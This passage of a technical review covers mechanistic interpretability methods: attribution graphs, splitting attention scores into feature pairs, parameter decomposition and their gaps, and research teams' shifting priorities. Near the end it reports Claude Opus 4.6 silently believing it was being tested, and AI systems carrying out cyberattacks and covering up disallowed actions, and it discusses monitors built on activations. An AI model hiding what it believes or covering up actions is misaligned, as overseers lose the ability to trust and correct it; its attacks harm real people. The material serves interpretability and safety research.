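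Cao and colleagues come closer to testing a mechanism in a case study of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. They trained ASPD on all 72 of the model's weight matrices. In one of the circuit's attention heads, they then deleted a pair of components from the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly each token attends to the others. This greatly weakened the head's attention to the repeated name, as they had predicted.

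In the case study, Cao and colleagues also found many components that respond to the token after a name, but only a few of them mattered. They say this could be feature splitting, or the components may differ in ways not yet identified. They still think ablation training has important advantages, partly because it should prevent feature splitting, but say adapting it to ASPD would take considerable work.

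## Parts of the computation that neither guarantee covers

Even if every error node and the delta component Δ were zero, an explanation could omit part of how the model works. Attribution graphs don't explain the attention patterns, and a sum of weight matrices doesn't describe the nonlinear functions between them.

### Attention patterns

An attention head scores the earlier tokens, converts the scores into attention weights with a softmax, and copies information from each token in proportion to its attention weight. An attribution graph traces the copied information but treats the attention weights as fixed, so it can't show why the head attended to one token rather than another.

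*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Given a prompt that mentions visits to Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". In the original graph, a strong edge runs directly from "Sally" features on the earlier "Sally" to the output. This explains very little, because it shows only that the model predicted "Sally" by attending to the earlier "Sally".

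The graph has no error node for this gap. Even if the CLT reconstructed every MLP output perfectly, making the graph's replacement and completeness scores both 1, the uninformative edge would still be there.

In another example, the model has to choose the year World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. It answers "B". The attribution graph has an edge from "B" features at the letter B in the question to the "B" output, but doesn't show how the model chose B over A and C. Kamath and colleagues say that this missing information makes attribution graphs useless for many prompts.

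### Splitting attention scores into features

Their remedy is to divide each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. The score depends on two residual-stream vectors, x_q at the token that attends (the query) and x_k at the token it may attend to (the key):

s = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

The matrix W_QK combines the head's query and key weights. An SAE writes each vector as a sum of features, a bias and a dictionary error, x = Σ aᵢdᵢ + b + e. Multiplying out the two sums gives

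s = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ(dᵢᵀ W_QK dⱼ) + (terms with a bias) + (terms with an error)

where i runs over the features of the query token and j over those of the key token. Researchers can then rank the terms and see which pairs contribute most.

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, this gives a two-step explanation. First-name features on "Sally" match title features on the preceding "Aunt", so some heads copy to "Sally" the information that it is an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads give higher attention scores to names, especially those of aunts and uncles, so they attend to "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the calculation of these scores only, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

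They had to do this in about 3% to 10% of the heads, probably because other heads start attending when some stop. When they fixed the attention patterns of the other heads, doing it in fewer than half as many heads was enough.

In the multiple-choice example, the important heads respond to "correct answer" features on option B. These heads tend to attend to correct answers in any text, and more strongly when the text calls for a multiple-choice reply. Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening the features on B, adding them to A or C, and tracking how Haiku's answer changed. But they couldn't fully explain how the model computes the "correct answer" features, because error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens.

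Sometimes the main difference between two answers lies in the attention patterns. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked if a banana is yellow and "No" when asked if it is red. In both cases, the features that lead to the answer receive strong input from features on "banana". The answers differ because different heads carry these inputs, not because of the modest differences in the inputs themselves. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set when it doesn't. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one, only where these heads compute their queries, changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

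### What the new method leaves out

An attention score can be divided exactly only if the error terms are included, and these can make up a larger share of the score than of what the head reads from either token. If features supply 80% of what the head reads from each of the two tokens and errors supply the rest, pairs of features account for only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the score. The other 36% involves an error from at least one token.

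Explaining a score also doesn't fully explain an attention pattern, because tokens compete in the softmax. If a head scores two tokens at 2 and 0, the first receives 88% of the attention. If the second score rises to 2, the first token's share falls to 50%, although its score and every term in it are unchanged. Researchers can calculate every token's terms, including the negative terms, but Kamath and colleagues have to search them by hand for the inhibitory effects that matter.

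The method also has a drawback elsewhere in the graph, because information can travel between two transcoder features several layers apart by many routes through the attention heads. With 16 heads per layer, each layer offers 17 choices, one for each head and one for skipping them all, which makes about 1.4 million routes over five layers. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues placed SAE features in the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer.

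Using SAEs to explain attention makes the explanation of the MLPs less reliable. SAEs don't replace the MLPs as transcoders do, so one feature's influence on another through an MLP is no longer linear. An edge may then be hard to interpret, or may describe the model's behaviour only very close to the original prompt. The two alternatives tested accumulated larger errors across layers, and error nodes dominated the resulting graphs.

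### Features that matter because they are off

A feature can affect an answer by being inactive, but such a feature has no edges to later nodes in the graphs that Ameisen and colleagues draw.

In Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. If the wording of a question adds 2 to the input of a "can't answer" feature and a familiar name adds −3, the total is −1, so the feature stays off and doesn't appear in the graph. Without the name, its input would be 2, and the model might refuse to answer. The transcoder may be perfectly accurate on this prompt, in which case no error would indicate that something is missing. A researcher could find the feature by asking about an unfamiliar name and comparing the two graphs, but would first have to suspect that the feature matters.

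Parameter decomposition should do somewhat better here. If a subcomponent keeps a neuron off and removing that subcomponent would change the output, the ablation tests require the decomposition to mark it as important. But the subcomponents that would use the neuron's output receive nothing from it while it is off, so they can count as unimportant. A list of the active subcomponents may therefore include the one that suppresses the neuron but omit those that would use the neuron's output.

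### Where subcomponents meet

The exact sum describes what each weight matrix does to its input, but not what happens when the outputs of several subcomponents reach the same nonlinear function. For example, if a ReLU neuron receives 2 from subcomponent A and −1 from subcomponent B, it outputs ReLU(2 − 1) = 1. Alone, A would produce an output of 2 and B an output of 0, which don't add up to 1. B lowers the output by 1 when A is present but has no effect when A is absent. The contributions of A and B add up exactly to the neuron's input, but there is no equally natural way to divide its output between them.

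Bushnaq and colleagues use attribution graphs to estimate how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but not how the subcomponents' effects combine. They write that they "have not yet explained the network's computational graph" and call their explanations incomplete.

Their estimates of strength can also be wrong because they use gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change and can badly underestimate the effect of removing a subcomponent altogether. If an attention head gives two tokens scores of 10 and 0, the first receives 99.995% of the attention. Based on the gradient, lowering the first token's score to 0 would reduce its share by about 0.05 percentage points, but the real reduction is 50 points.

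To see how often subcomponents meet, Bushnaq and colleagues made a preliminary measurement at the MLP neurons. For two subcomponents c and c′ of an MLP's first matrix, they calculated

I(c, c′) = [Σᵢ |u_c,i| |u_c′,i| / Σᵢ u_c,i²] × [Σₜ |h_c,t| |h_c′,t| / Σₜ h_c,t²]

Here i indexes neurons and t indexes tokens. u_c,i is what c writes to neuron i, and h_c,t is the causal importance of c at token t multiplied by v_c·x. The first factor measures how much the two subcomponents write to the same neurons, and the second measures how much they are active on the same tokens. The value is always 1 when a subcomponent is compared with itself.

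The measure I isn't symmetric. Suppose c is active on 100 tokens and writes 1 to a single neuron, while c′ is active on only 10 of those tokens and writes 0.5 to that neuron and 0.5 to another. If every active h is 1, then I(c, c′) = 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, but I(c′, c) = 1 × 1 = 1. Someone could therefore describe what c does while mostly ignoring c′, but couldn't describe what c′ does without c.

In the model's first layer, most values were much smaller than 1. Many of the large ones were between subcomponents that a clustering algorithm had already grouped, and others came from a few subcomponents that interact with almost everything. The second layer had particularly many large values, which Bushnaq and colleagues think may be another sign that the layer's decomposition went wrong.

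Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that strong interactions are uncommon because subcomponents that interact with many others would be hard to ablate safely. The evidence for this is weak, since the measure ignores the signs of the contributions and their effect on the model's output. They say they don't yet know whether people will be able to interpret these interactions well enough to reverse engineer a network.

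Attention scores are easier to handle because the head multiplies its query and key vectors before it applies the softmax. Bushnaq and colleagues can study a score as a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents. For example, one pair in the second layer detects the word "it" followed by a verb such as "is". With exact summation, this sum contains no dictionary errors, though it still includes Δ and the inactive subcomponents. The pairs often span several heads, and Bushnaq and colleagues criticise Kamath and colleagues' method for not finding such units. However, the softmax comes after the sum, so the competition between tokens still needs a separate explanation.

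The clustering algorithm groups subcomponents that matter at the same token. It may therefore fail to group the query and key parts of one attention mechanism, because they may never act on the same token.

### Weights outside the sum

VPD splits the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the embedding matrix, which assigns each token its initial vector. Based on the model's dimensions, the 24 matrices contain about 28.3 million weights, or 42% of the model's 67 million. An embedding matrix with 50,277 tokens and 768 dimensions contains another 38.6 million. Together these make up about 67 million weights, so the model probably reuses the embedding matrix at the end to compute the logits.

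The components that Bushnaq and colleagues describe as summing to the model's weights cover fewer than half of those weights. Leaving out the rest matters little at the input, where each token selects its own vector and there is not much to decompose. But at the output, the model multiplies the final residual stream by the whole unembedding matrix, and the decomposition doesn't split this step into simpler parts.

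### What a label leaves out

Even a true label can be too broad, leaving out most of what determines when a feature or subcomponent activates. Suppose a feature labeled "legal text" is active on 100 tokens in a sample of a million, all of them in contracts. If the sample contains 10,000 tokens of legal text, someone relying on the label would expect the feature to be active 100 times as often as it is.

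Errors in feature labels build up along a path. If each label in a chain of five features predicts the next step correctly 80% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, all five predictions are correct about 33% of the time. The graph scores don't measure these errors, and neither do VPD's reconstruction losses, which are computed with the actual subcomponents rather than their labels. A direct test would replace the activations with predictions from the labels and measure how much worse the model performed.

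Labels may also depend on the prompt. Kamath and colleagues name each attention head after what it does in the example under study, and don't expect it to do only that in other texts. They also say that their diagrams greatly simplify the attention scores. For example, when the prompt names "Aunt Mary Sue", at least two kinds of match help the model find "Sue", one based on "Mary" and one on names of aunts and uncles. Several weaker matches also contribute.

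*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a language model together. One writes a text about an activation, and the other reconstructs the activation from the text alone. The reconstruction error indicates how much information the text leaves out. The explanations became more informative during training on three Claude models, and they helped reveal cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

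Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the training doesn't explicitly reward explanations for being interpretable or faithful. The second model could use details in the text that mean nothing to a human reader. A good reconstruction shows that the text describes the activation well, but not that it explains how the model computed the activation.

For weight components, part of the difficulty is measuring how much of a computation has been explained. VPD looks for a short description of the weights that matter on an input, but Bushnaq and colleagues concede that this is only a proxy for a short description of the computation. They have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, so of two explanations with 200 subcomponents each, one could be much harder to understand than the other. Without such a measure, it is unclear what it would mean to say that a set of labels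 explains 70% of a computation.

### How much completeness researchers seek

Some leading teams no longer make a full explanation their main goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them.

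Anthropic's team, which developed circuit tracing, described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at other levels of abstraction. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving more tractable.

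Lindsey also gives practical reasons for the change. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people may learn less from reading it. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want to know what led to this behaviour. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating activations into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. Such a monitor could be useful without explaining most of a computation, as long as it doesn't miss the dangerous part.

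Researchers at Goodfire still hope to reverse engineer whole models by combining explanations of individual inputs. So far, Bushnaq and colleagues have traced a few paths by hand for a few prompts, and plan to automate this. But they also suggest narrower decompositions, such as the targeted ones Vigouroux and Sharkey later carried out.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the same company, is more optimistic. It argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, so researchers can study the network directly instead of training a second model to untangle it. If this is right, there is no dictionary error, and each part includes its own nonlinear function. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if it holds, researchers would still have to explain the attention patterns and find out how much the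 neurons' labels leave out.
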